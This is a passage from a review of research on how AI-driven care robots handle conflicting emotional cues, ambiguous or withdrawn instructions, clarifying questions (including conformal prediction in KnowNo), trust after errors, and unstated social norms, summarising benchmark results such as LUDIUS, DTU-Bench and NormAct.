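The contrast with the classifiers doesn't prove that GPT-audio fails to reconcile conflicting cues either. The classifiers may have done better because they had learned from labelled examples in the same collection, while GPT-audio had only a prompt. Jing and Laban acknowledge this and also report that the *Friends* result disappears when a different network estimates the emotion in the voice. The effect is well supported only for GPT-audio. Their study does establish that a mismatch is a warning sign, and a developer could have a robot act more cautiously when the score is high.

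Jing and Laban's results also qualify the German finding about context. When they gave GPT-audio the preceding lines of dialogue from *Friends*, its accuracy rose by three to four percentage points. Context can evidently help if the model can tell which line to judge.

### When the face disagrees with the voice

Han and colleagues, who described the man with the calm voice and the sorrowful face, built a benchmark of 1,500 film and television clips. Only the face matches the true emotion in 500 of them, only the voice does in another 500, and both do in the remaining 500. Emotion-LLaMA, previously the best specialised model, scored 49.6% when only the face matched, 55.8% when only the voice did, and 61.5% when both did.

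Emotion-LLaMA thus favours the voice over the face. Han and colleagues think this is partly because the model turns each clip into 256 visual tokens but only one audio token, and relies on the compact audio signal rather than the spread-out visual information. When they trained versions with more and more copies of the audio token, the preference shrank, and at 256 copies it reversed.

Across these studies, models tend to follow text over voice and voice over face, the reverse of the 7-38-55 rule. Some of their reliance on voice may be reliance on words, since the soundtrack contains the dialogue.

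The benchmark assumes that when face and voice conflict, one is right and the other is wrong. AI models labelled each clip from the face, from the voice and from everything together, and human annotators checked the labels. The researchers treated the emotion that two of the three labels agreed on as the true one, and discarded clips where all three differed. This suits masking, but a resident who is both happy for her daughter and sad to lose her would have no correct label.

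### Attempted remedies

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. When Billa added a statement that the transcript was "deliberately corrupted", the rate at which Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false version fell from 19% to 3.8% in English and Japanese. Making the model transcribe the audio before answering raised the rate to 33%. A developer who sends both audio and a transcript could therefore include a warning about the transcript, though the model might then ignore a correct one too.

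Banerjee and colleagues changed Qwen2-Audio's internal processing to try to make it follow the voice over the text. Multiplying the strength of the audio signal by up to five didn't work, and at the highest setting the model's accuracy on easy items fell from 100% to 10%. Weakening the text worked better. When they blocked the model's middle layers from passing the text's false claim about emotion to the words being generated, the share of free-form answers that repeated the claim fell from 100% to 38%. Blocking only the final step of a multiple-choice answer had no effect, because the claim had already spread to the words between it and the answer. The experiment used few items, and the block applies to true claims as well as false ones.

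To handle conflicts between face and voice, Han and colleagues trained separate small modules for visual input and for everything else. They also shifted attention toward the picture, but only in the parts of the network that relied most on sound. Scores rose by 6.8 points when the face was right, 4.5 when the voice was right and 5.3 when the two agreed. An earlier method that boosted attention to the picture throughout the network had improved results when the face was right but worsened them when the voice was right.

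*InconVAD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead checks for a mismatch first and combines the channels only if there isn't one. Its detector was 92.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the best earlier method. The test was probably easier than real life, because every mismatched pair was a neutral sentence in an emotional voice and none had warm words in a cold voice. The detector may therefore have learned little more than to notice emotional voices in that set of recordings.

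The design would still suit a robot because it keeps the readings of words and voice separate when they conflict. Averaging them would score "Great, just what I needed", said in a flat voice, as close to neutral. A planner given "positive words, flat voice" and the fact that the robot had just spilled the soup would be much more likely to work out that the robot should fetch a cloth.

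## Ambiguous instructions, asking and recovering from mistakes

The robot goes to fetch a cloth for the spilled soup, and the resident calls out, "The blue one." If two blue cloths hang by the sink, her instruction is ambiguous. If she is pointing at a white cloth, her words contradict her gesture. She may shout "No, leave it" when the robot is already holding a cloth, or a nurse may order the robot to mop the floor first.

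A quick question would resolve the ambiguity about the two blue cloths, and probably the pointing too. When the resident changes her mind, the robot mainly has to stop. If she and the nurse want different things, both orders may be clear, so asking either of them what she meant won't resolve the conflict.

### An instruction with several readings

A robot can resolve some ambiguities by looking around first. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), the robot moves to get the views it lacks, and asks a question only if it has a fairly complete picture of the scene and still can't tell what the person wants. It uses the names and labels it has seen, so it could ask "the oat milk or the soya milk?" instead of "which carton?" In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a robot explores an unfamiliar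 place for cups or drinks when someone says "I'm thirsty".

A robot can resolve other ambiguous requests by remembering what each person likes. "The usual, please" may mean black coffee from one person and a latte with syrup from her housemate. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes such requests in a test of AI models controlling a simulated household robot, with 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in three households rose from 67.0% to 77.4% when it had a searchable memory instead of the full text of every earlier scene.

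In the LUDIUS episodes on ambiguous instructions, the robot has to decide whether to act, wait or ask a question that resolves the specific uncertainty. The best models from six developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, passed about 88% of these episodes on average. A real home would be harder, because in LUDIUS the residents are simulated, the software identifies the speaker for the model, and the designers made sure each situation has one appropriate outcome.

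### Words and a pointing hand that disagree

Early systems used gestures to supply what the words left out. In *Robi Butler* (2024), if an instruction contained "this" or "here", the robot took it to mean whatever the user had most recently selected with a gesture. If several objects matched a request, it asked which one the user meant. The gesture rule works for "bring me this", but "the blue one" contains neither word, so the robot would probably ignore where the user was pointing.

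Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, treat both as evidence. A vision-language model estimates from the words how likely each object is. The line from the person's eye through the fingertip gives a second estimate, which allows for errors in judging depth and the direction of the hand. The system combines the two in roughly the way Bayes' rule would:

$$P(\text{object} \mid \text{words, gesture}) \propto P(\text{object} \mid \text{words}) \times P(\text{gesture} \mid \text{object}).$$

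The robot acts if the result is clear enough and otherwise asks. Suppose a person's words make it 90% likely that she means the blue cloth, but her gesture is nine times as likely if she means the white one. The two cloths are then equally likely, so the robot should ask. If she is pointing from across the room and the gesture is only twice as likely for the white cloth, blue is still 82% likely.

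Lu and colleagues' system beat every method they compared it with on a real-world benchmark. But they describe words and gesture as complementary cues, and multiplying probabilities may not account for why the two contradict each other. If the resident is colour-blind or said the wrong word, her pointing is much better evidence than her words.

Letting people point helps even when their words and gestures don't conflict. *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models* (2023) reports that robots followed instructions more successfully with gestures than with language alone. *DeicticVLA* (2026) describes a single robot model that accepts words, a gesture or both, so a person can point to one cloth among several that look alike instead of describing it.

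### An order the speaker takes back

Language models are good at understanding that someone has changed her mind, and in LUDIUS they also averaged about 88% on episodes in which a resident changed or withdrew a request while the robot was acting on it. But the simulator leaves out motor control, and many of the models that produce a robot's movements are very bad at changing course.

In *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these vision-language-action models on a simulated robot arm. The models completed 95.8% of the original object-handling tasks on average. When the instruction changed partway through to name a different object, they completed 1.6% of the tasks. They often finished the original task first.

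Real arms have the same problem. *Causeway* (2026) reports that one robot arm switched successfully 42.9% of the time when the new instruction came midway through its approach to an object, but only 14.3% when it came just before the grasp. The likely cause is the training data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) explains that a gripper that has reached an object in the recordings nearly always grasps it, so the model learns to continue whatever the camera shows it doing. GE-Act 2.0, a newer model, did redirect itself in such tests, after drifting briefly towards the old target.

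A robot may not obey even a command to stop. *DeRail* (2026) trained a model on the command "remain still", then gave that command while the arm was reaching for a bowl, but the arm kept moving. Handling stopping outside the movement model is safer. *VITA-E* (2025) uses two models so that one can interrupt the other, and its robot stopped on command in all 30 trials. It switched tasks in 93.3% of trials, and when it failed to switch, it answered the new order in words without acting on it.

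Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple script that opens the gripper and moves the arm back before the robot starts the new instruction. Success rose from 2% to 38% for one model and from 8% to 48% for another. However, letting go sometimes moved objects in unwanted ways, which could cause a spill if the robot were holding a bowl of soup.

### Orders from two people

LUDIUS classifies conflicting requests under negotiation and persuasion, a skill that requires the robot to offer terms each person can decline and revise them after a refusal. The models averaged between 63% and 68% on this skill, at least 20 points below their score on ambiguous instructions. All the leading models also did worst in the simulated week devoted to requests that affect several people.

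GPT-6 Astra did best that week, passing 77 of 100 episodes. A second model, used as a judge, rated Astra's attempted response appropriate in 90 of them. So in at least 13 of its 23 failures, Astra attempted an appropriate response but didn't complete it.

The robot can resolve some conflicts by doing one thing after the other, such as handing over the cloth and then mopping. For the rest, it has to know who decides. The resident presumably has the last word about her blouse, and the nurse about a wet floor that someone could slip on. People who aren't in the room may also have a stake. The scene-building instructions in *RobotValues* (2026), a test of household robots when people's values conflict, call for a list of everyone the decision materially affects. A robot may also get a clear, unopposed order that it should refuse on moral grounds, and a clarifying question wouldn't change that.

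### When a question is worth asking

A robot should ask when the expected loss of its best available action exceeds the cost of asking:

$$\min_a \sum_m P(m)\,L(a,m) > c.$$

Here $P(m)$ is the chance that the person means $m$, $L(a,m)$ is the loss from doing $a$ when she means $m$, and $c$ is the loss from asking the question.

Say the robot is 80% sure which cloth the resident wants, and a mistake counts as a loss of 10 and a question as a loss of 1. Acting on its best guess has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1, so it should ask. With these losses, it should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If the wrong cloth counts as a loss of only 3, the expected loss is 0.6 and the robot should hand over its best guess.

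The best action doesn't always match the most likely interpretation. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that a resident has finished her lunch. If we assign a loss of 10 to taking the tray while she is still eating and a loss of 1 to leaving a finished tray on the table, taking it has an expected loss of 2 and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.8. The robot should therefore leave the tray without asking and come back later.

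The rule also assumes that the person answers correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is no better than guessing. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* that hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and then to more questions. Their system therefore weighs how well a question would separate the candidate objects against how easily a person could answer it.

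### When the robot's confidence is wrong

The rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

Suppose a robot's model reports 95% confidence on a batch of commands but gets only 70% of them right. Based on that confidence, the expected loss from acting is 0.5, less than the loss of 1 from asking a question, so the robot never asks. Its actual loss averages 3 per command. If the model instead reports 70% confidence and is right 95% of the time, the robot asks about every command, at a loss of 1 each, when acting would have an expected loss of only 0.5.

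*CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance overestimate their ability to interpret vague commands, and that asking clarifying questions brings the results closer to what people wanted. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, also found such models overconfident when they judged a robot's possible actions against an ambiguous instruction. Having the model reason step by step didn't reliably fix this, because in some set-ups it then asked for clarification nearly every time.

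### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. This statistical method sets a threshold based on how much confidence the model gave to the right answers in past cases, and works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. In one of their examples, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

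1. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 situations like those the robot will meet, and label the right action in each. For every situation, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action.
2. They sort the scores and choose a cut-off that covers the share of cases they want to get right. For a target of 85%, this is the 341st smallest score.
3. When the robot receives the order about the bowl, a language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
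4. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
5. The software keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, it keeps those with at least 0.2.
6. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If the plastic bowl has 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both are left, and the robot asks the person to choose.

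The method guarantees that the right option is in the set at least as often as the target requires:

$$P(\text{right option in the set}) \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate the user will accept. The reasoning is simple. If the new situation comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues also made the cut-off slightly stricter, so that they could be 99% confident of the guarantee with the particular 400 situations they had.

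Poor confidence estimates therefore lead to more questions rather than more mistakes. GPT-3.5, for example, favoured options D and E over A and B. With that model, KnowNo still reached its planning target for a set of kitchen tasks but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

The guarantee depends on the robot being used in conditions similar to those in which it was calibrated. If the researchers calibrate the robot with people who say "bowl" for a bowl, the guarantee may not hold for residents who say "dish". Ren and colleagues also assume that people answer faithfully, that the robot has identified the objects correctly, and that it can carry out whatever action it chooses.

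The guarantee also doesn't cover each case separately. In the kitchen tasks, the robot acted without help a third of the time. If all the errors that an 85% target allows fell in that third, nearly half of its unassisted actions would be wrong. This worst case is unlikely, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out. The target also treats heating the wrong plastic bowl as equal to starting a fire with the metal one. A developer would still have to use the penalties in the rule for asking to choose a stricter target for dangerous tasks.

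### Newer robots that ask

Yuan and colleagues dropped KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Their system generates ten possible movements for a robot arm, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model compares these descriptions with the instruction, and conformal prediction decides which outcomes to keep and whether to keep the option "none of the above". If one outcome is left, the arm acts. If several are left, the system asks a question, and if only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to demonstrate the movement.

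Yuan and colleagues also changed how the model arrives at its confidence, by having it list what the user might want before it evaluates the options. Without this step, a model told to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side" tends to pick the right-hand hole if all ten predicted movements end there, even though the user may be left-handed. On ambiguous instructions, calibration and questions together raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but with 20 trials per condition that is a difference of only three trials.

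Stronger models still misjudge what a robot can do. In the LUDIUS episodes on safety, the most common failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without getting help from a responsible adult in the house.

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, tested how much the guarantee depends on familiar conditions, using simulated agents that follow directions through buildings. One wrong turn changes everything an agent sees afterwards, so they calibrated on the worst step of each route. When the test routes came from the same pool as the calibration routes, the set contained the right choice at every step as often as guaranteed. In new buildings, it did so less often than guaranteed for five of the six combinations of model and dataset. A robot calibrated elsewhere and then used in a care home would face a similar change of conditions.

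They also measured what asking achieves. Whenever the set of possible moves grew too large, a simulated helper supplied the right one.

| Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

Each extra question helps less than the ones before. Raising the ask rate from 6.4% to 32.3% added 14 points, but more than doubling it from there added fewer than 8.

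### The cost of too many questions

Feliren and colleagues used a program as the helper, and unlike a resident, it never made a mistake or lost patience. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes. KnowNo raised the arm's success rate from 38% to 74%, just under the 75% target, but the arm asked for help in 92% of trials. A resident who had to answer questions that often might prefer to do the task herself.

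The rule for asking can allow for this by giving each successive question a higher penalty. Suppose the first question at a meal has a penalty of 1, the second 2 and the third 3, while acting on a guess has an expected loss of 2. The robot should then ask the first question, the second breaks even, and the robot should guess rather than ask a third. Someone who is tired of questions may also say "either" just to end the conversation, so later answers will probably be less useful.

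The robot can instead say what it is about to do ("I'll bring the blue one on the left") and pause. This takes less effort from the resident, who has to speak only if the robot is wrong. It works only if she hears the robot and it can stop when she objects, which DTU-Bench and DeRail suggest many robots can't yet do reliably.

### Noticing a mistake and correcting it

Even a robot that asks good questions will make mistakes, and it has to notice them before it can repair them. The best evidence on this is SHREC, Lee and colleagues' annotated videos of people talking with the robot Jibo. Of its 10,353 annotations, about 43% mark errors and 56% mark moments of social competence. The largest group concerns conversational mechanics, such as taking turns and replying on time.

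The table gives accuracy on three of the tests. Random guessing would score about 0.50 on the first and 0.20 on the other two, which offer five options each.

| | People | Best model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot make a social error? | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Why was it an error? | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| What should it have done instead? | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The best model on the first test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did barely better than chance. GPT-4o did best on the other two after seeing worked examples, but with the same kind of examples it scored only 0.40 at noticing errors. A robot running GPT-4o could often choose a suitable correction once someone had pointed out a mistake, but it couldn't be relied on to notice the mistake on its own.

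The gap between people and GPT-4o on corrections is too small to mean much, since the model's score has a standard deviation of 0.07. People probably score low because the answer marked correct is one annotator's suggestion, and some of the alternatives, which come from other clips, may be just as sensible. The test also covers what the robot should have done rather than what it should do next. For example, a robot that has interrupted someone should have waited, but now it has to apologise and let her finish.

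Gemini 2.5 Pro was the newest model that Lee and colleagues tested, but LUDIUS gives some idea of how later models would do. In one example, the robot has left a box in a walkway and a resident says, "Wow, you've really made plenty of room." To pass, the robot has to recognise the sarcasm as a complaint and move the box. Models averaged about 88% on the group of episodes that includes this kind of irony.

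That is a large improvement if it carries over to real conversations, but the tests differ too much to compare directly. The simulated resident complains out loud, while people talking with Jibo may have let its errors pass without comment. Kim and colleagues also start every episode with a history in which the robot has behaved correctly, so their results don't measure how well a model recovers after its own mistakes have accumulated.

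The robot can also learn from a correction. Suppose it thought there was an 80% chance that the resident wanted the left-hand blue cloth, 15% the right-hand one and 5% the white one. If she tells it that the left-hand cloth is wrong, the probabilities of the other two rise to 75% and 25%. The next guess has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 2 for the first, so the robot now has more reason to ask. A second mistake would also probably annoy her more than the first, which is a further reason to ask.

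### Trust after a robot's errors

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied how people react when a humanoid robot breaks the rules of conversation. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the experiment. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot, Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of the men, and said the same things to the rest without moving.

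The men chatted and made decisions with Pepper, such as which item would be most useful on a desert island. Pepper argued for a different choice, and the researchers recorded how often the men changed their minds. Pepper made no errors in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices illogically. Its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and they reported much less trust in both versions of the robot.

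The expressive version's errors also produced more activity in parts of the brain that people use to reason about other minds. Oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, rose after the errors, and men with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less and followed its advice less often. The researchers interpret this as wariness, as if the men were reacting to a rude person rather than a faulty machine.

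It is less clear that expressiveness made the loss of trust larger. Drexel University quotes Krueger as saying that mistakes have worse consequences for a charming robot. But *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, but that expressiveness changed how the men's brains handled the errors. The chain from brain activity to oxytocin to lower trust comes from exploratory analyses, so it needs confirming.

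The robot always made its errors in the last session of the main experiment, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed to the results. A check with the order varied found small effects in the same direction. DT Next's *New brain study* reports that the participants were all young men, they met only one model of robot, and the sensor covered only the front of the brain. Ayaz also owns a small share of the company that makes the sensors. None of this casts much doubt on the main finding that errors reduced trust in the robot, but the study provides little basis for predicting how an 85-year-old woman would react to a clumsy care robot.

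George Mason University quotes the view that trust should be "calibrated rather than simply maximized", meaning that people's confidence in a robot should match its reliability. Pepper was giving illogical advice, so the men were right to stop following it. The researchers now plan to test whether a robot can win back trust by admitting an error or apologising. If an apology restored trust without making the robot more reliable, people would trust it too much.

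## Noticing that an unstated norm applies

A nurse asks the robot to fetch her a cup of tea from the trolley in the lounge, where four residents are queueing. Her request is clear, so asking her what she means wouldn't help. She doesn't tell the robot to join the back of the queue, because she wouldn't need to tell a person, so the robot has to recognise that a rule applies.

### What makes a rule a social norm

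In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Bicchieri defines social norms by what people expect of each other. On her account, queueing is a norm among the residents if enough of them know the rule and prefer to follow it as long as they believe that most others will queue (an empirical expectation) and that most others think they ought to queue (a normative expectation). Some people also need the threat of a sanction, such as a sharp remark, but a norm can exist without anyone enforcing it.

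One way to tell a norm from other regular behaviour is to ask what people would do if their expectations changed. In *Norms in the Wild*, a later book, Bicchieri gives using umbrellas as an example of a custom, a habit that many people share. People would use umbrellas in the rain whatever anyone else did. With a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, people mainly want to do the same as everyone else. Sweden's switch from the left to the right in September 1967 went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to be the only driver on the left. A queue is harder to keep up, because each resident would get tea sooner by pushing in. Laws, unlike all of these, are written down and backed by formal penalties, and moral rules can hold whatever people expect of each other.

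A robot's camera can record what people do but not what they expect of each other. Brushing teeth every morning and queuing for tea are both regular patterns among residents, but only queuing is a norm. Many norms forbid something, so when people follow them there is no action to record. A robot could watch a corridor for weeks without discovering that people mustn't stare at strangers.

### Knowing, noticing and complying

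At the tea trolley, the robot might not know that people queue. It might know about queues but treat these four residents as obstacles to steer around. Or it might recognise the queue and go to the front anyway, because the nurse wants her tea.

Bicchieri argues that people often notice automatically that a norm applies. They compare a new situation with similar ones they remember, and the match brings a norm to mind in a split second. Which norm comes to mind depends on the cues around them, which is why people put up signs. She mentions posters put up along the Italian coast to ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, although sailors presumably already know they shouldn't.

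Most tests of whether AI models understand norms use questions such as "Is this behaviour acceptable?", which reveal that a norm is at stake. These tests can't show whether the model would have noticed the norm unprompted.

### Reaching the goal without following the norm

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models without giving any such hint. The test has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road to reach a bin, collecting a toy from a pickup point with a queue, or asking for directions when some people nearby are deep in conversation. The model receives the goal, a picture from the robot's viewpoint, a copy of the picture with the objects numbered, and a list of 18 actions, including walking to an object, picking it up, speaking to someone and waiting. It writes a plan, the simulator carries it out, and the model can continue for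 up to three rounds.

The model can reach each goal by following the norm or by breaking it, and the researchers confirmed that every scene has at least one plan that reaches the goal and follows the norm. They scored only the model's actions, so a model that gave an explanation in favour of politeness and then pushed in would fail. A model that reached the bin by crossing the road in the wrong place would also fail.

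GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene with the goal alone, with the goal and a broad reminder ("Please follow traffic rules"), and with the goal and the specific rule ("Remember to use the crosswalk when crossing the road"). The table gives percentages of all trials.

| | Goal only | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm followed | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |
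| Norm followed and goal reached (joint success) | 20.3 | 34.5 | 50.6 |
| Norm followed but goal missed | 4.4 | 9.4 | 13.2 |

When given only the goal, the models reached it in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in just 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, nearly half, they reached the goal by breaking the norm.

The effect of the reminder is the best evidence that the models had already learned some of these norms. "Please follow traffic rules" doesn't mention a crossing, so a model that starts using the crossing when given this prompt must have learned the rule beforehand. The further gain from stating the rule is weaker evidence, because that prompt also supplies the rule.

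Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the percentage of trials in which the models followed the norm in six of the eleven tasks.

| | Goal only | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to someone | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Staying out of a private room | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Putting back a shared mop | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| Offering an older person the seat | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 |
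| Using the crossing | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| Joining the queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |

Failing to notice the norm explains the results for giving way very well, since a broad reminder was nearly enough to correct the models' mistakes. It explains the results for crossings and queues much less well. Even when explicitly told not to cut in line, the models got the queue wrong about two-thirds of the time. They may have had trouble turning the rule into movements, because a planner has to work out where the queue ends and go there before it approaches the counter. If so, a robot at the tea trolley could notice the queue, try to respect it, and still end up in the wrong place.

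### Relevant facts and general rules

To find out what kind of help the models lacked, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of hint. The first was a person's short description of the relevant facts in the scene. For the road, it mentioned that a marked crossing was visible between the robot and its destination, but not that the robot should use it. The second was a set of five general norms, the best matches from a software search of NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for particular situations. The third was written by NormPredictor, a small model the researchers had trained for the purpose.

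| Hint given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Broad reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Rule stated | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| Relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Retrieved norms | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| NormPredictor's hint | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

Providing the relevant facts raised compliance almost as much as stating the rule, while providing retrieved norms hardly changed it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is picking out the evidence that matters in a scene, and that access to general norms is a smaller problem.

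The comparison supports that conclusion only in part. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so the search may have found the wrong rules. The descriptions also weren't entirely neutral, because someone who knew the norm had chosen which facts to include, and mentioning a crossing suggests that it matters. The description of the private room even told the model to consider whether it should enter. The result shows that Gemini could usually act properly once a person had selected the facts, but not whether it had failed to detect the crossing in the picture or had detected it and didn't treat it as important.

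NormPredictor is a first attempt at automating that selection. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, but it had trained on 1,100 generated pictures of the same eleven tasks, so its training data already covered every norm in the test. When the researchers gave it only the goal, without the picture, its hints still raised compliance to 36.7%, but joint success fell to 15.8%, lower than with no hint. A care-home robot would need a version that works on norms outside its training set.

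### Following the norm and missing the goal

As the guidance became more explicit, the models made different mistakes. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, to classify the cause of each failure. When the tested models were given only the goal, it attributed failures in 47.3% of all trials to missing the norm and in 6.8% to a trade-off, meaning that the tested model pursued the goal at the norm's expense or the norm at the goal's expense. When the rule was stated, the figures were 12.5% and 21.9%.

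These labels are rough. They matched one researcher's verdict in 97 of 120 cases, and the researcher could see the label while deciding. They also attribute an oddly large number of failures to not recognising a norm that the prompt had just stated. But the main scores, which don't rely on the labels, show the same trend. The share of trials in which the models followed the norm but missed the goal tripled, from 4.4% to 13.2%. Some increase was likely anyway, because a model can't give up the goal to follow a norm it hasn't recognised.

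In the task of asking for directions, stating the rule against interrupting people raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but joint success fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. Some models probably avoided interrupting anyone by never asking for directions. A robot with a strict rule about queues might likewise stay out of the way and fail to bring the nurse her tea.

### How much the NormAct scores show

NormAct tests short plans in synthetic scenes. The simulator handles the robot's movements, and its cameras lack the noise of real ones. The three models attempted each scene once per condition, and newer models have since replaced them.

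The researchers also chose the norms, and some of their choices are debatable. In one task, a friend asks the robot to help find his ball, which is in a bedroom with an open door. Going in counts as a breach, though many guests would take the request as permission. In another, the robot is hungry and wants to eat some bread, and the norm is to wash the bowl afterwards. No model did so without guidance, but a plan that ends once the bread is eaten still fulfils the instruction. Another of the norms, using a crossing, is closer to a convention or a law than to a social norm by Bicchieri's definitions.

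There is no human baseline either. People leave mops lying about and taps running, so 24.7% should probably be compared with a human score some way below 100%.

### Judging norms in stories and videos

Models do much better when they only have to answer questions about norms. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about five norms, including keeping one's place in a line and offering a seat to an older person. The models had to name the norm, say whether anyone had broken it, and identify any praise or scolding that followed. They answered 95% of the questions correctly from the text and 84% from comic strips of the same stories. GPT-4o did best, with 99% on text and 93% on comic strips.

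The models had the most trouble with stories in which someone scolds the bystanders for failing to scold the offender. The test was otherwise easy, with well-known norms and mostly yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers set the correct answers, although outside raters who checked two of the five norms agreed with those answers at least 95% of the time.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes judging harder by using situations in which norms conflict. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the person wearing the camera has to weigh helping against staying safe. The model chooses the best of five actions and the best reason for it. On 1,853 questions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The researchers removed questions that models could answer without the video, which lowered the models' scores. All the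 annotators were from the United States.

Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 of these tasks and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. These findings seem to conflict with those of NormAct, where facts about the scene helped so much, but both may reflect the same failure. When a model sees the mud but doesn't realise that it matters, the error can be described as poor reasoning or as missing the relevant evidence.

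EgoNormia also tested how much a description of a scene helps. Rezaei and colleagues replaced the video with a detailed description written by another model that hadn't been told which facts mattered. GPT-4o scored 17.7% with the question alone, 21.0% with the description and 39.8% with the video. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more from the description but also did best with the video. This suggests that the descriptions in NormAct helped largely because a person had picked out the right facts.

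Retrieval worked better here than in NormAct. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when the model was given five worked examples from similar situations, but only to 41.3% with random examples. A file of past incidents and how staff handled them would therefore probably help a care-home robot more than a long list of general rules.

### Moving among people

Social navigation means moving through a space shared with people without endangering them or breaking their norms. Early systems used hand-written rules, such as keeping a set distance from everyone. That rule prevents collisions but doesn't cover much of what people care about. A robot that stays a metre away from everyone could still roll between two residents who are talking three metres apart.

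Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, tested whether vision-language models understand such scenes. They took 60 clips, each with about seven pedestrians, from robots that people had steered through crowds on a university campus. They wrote 4,968 questions about where people were, how they moved, and whether and how they were interacting with the robot. At least five people answered the questions for each clip.

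A model's score is the share of those people who gave the same answer as the model, averaged across questions. If three out of five say the robot is giving way to a pedestrian, a model that agrees with them scores 0.6 on that question. Because people often disagree, a model that always chose the most popular answer would score only 0.74.

| | All questions | Position | Movement | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
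| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini (best model) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The best model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But simple rules that used only the pedestrians' positions did slightly better, even on the questions about interaction, so these questions may not require much social understanding. The models are from 2025 or earlier. Munje and colleagues consider reasoning models like o4-mini too slow to steer a robot in real time.

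In a smaller experiment, the models chose where the robot should go next, and extra information about the scene brought their choices closer to those of the human operators. This fits the NormAct result and suggests that a robot could use one program to track people's positions and a larger model for the social judgement.

### Whether models know the norms they break

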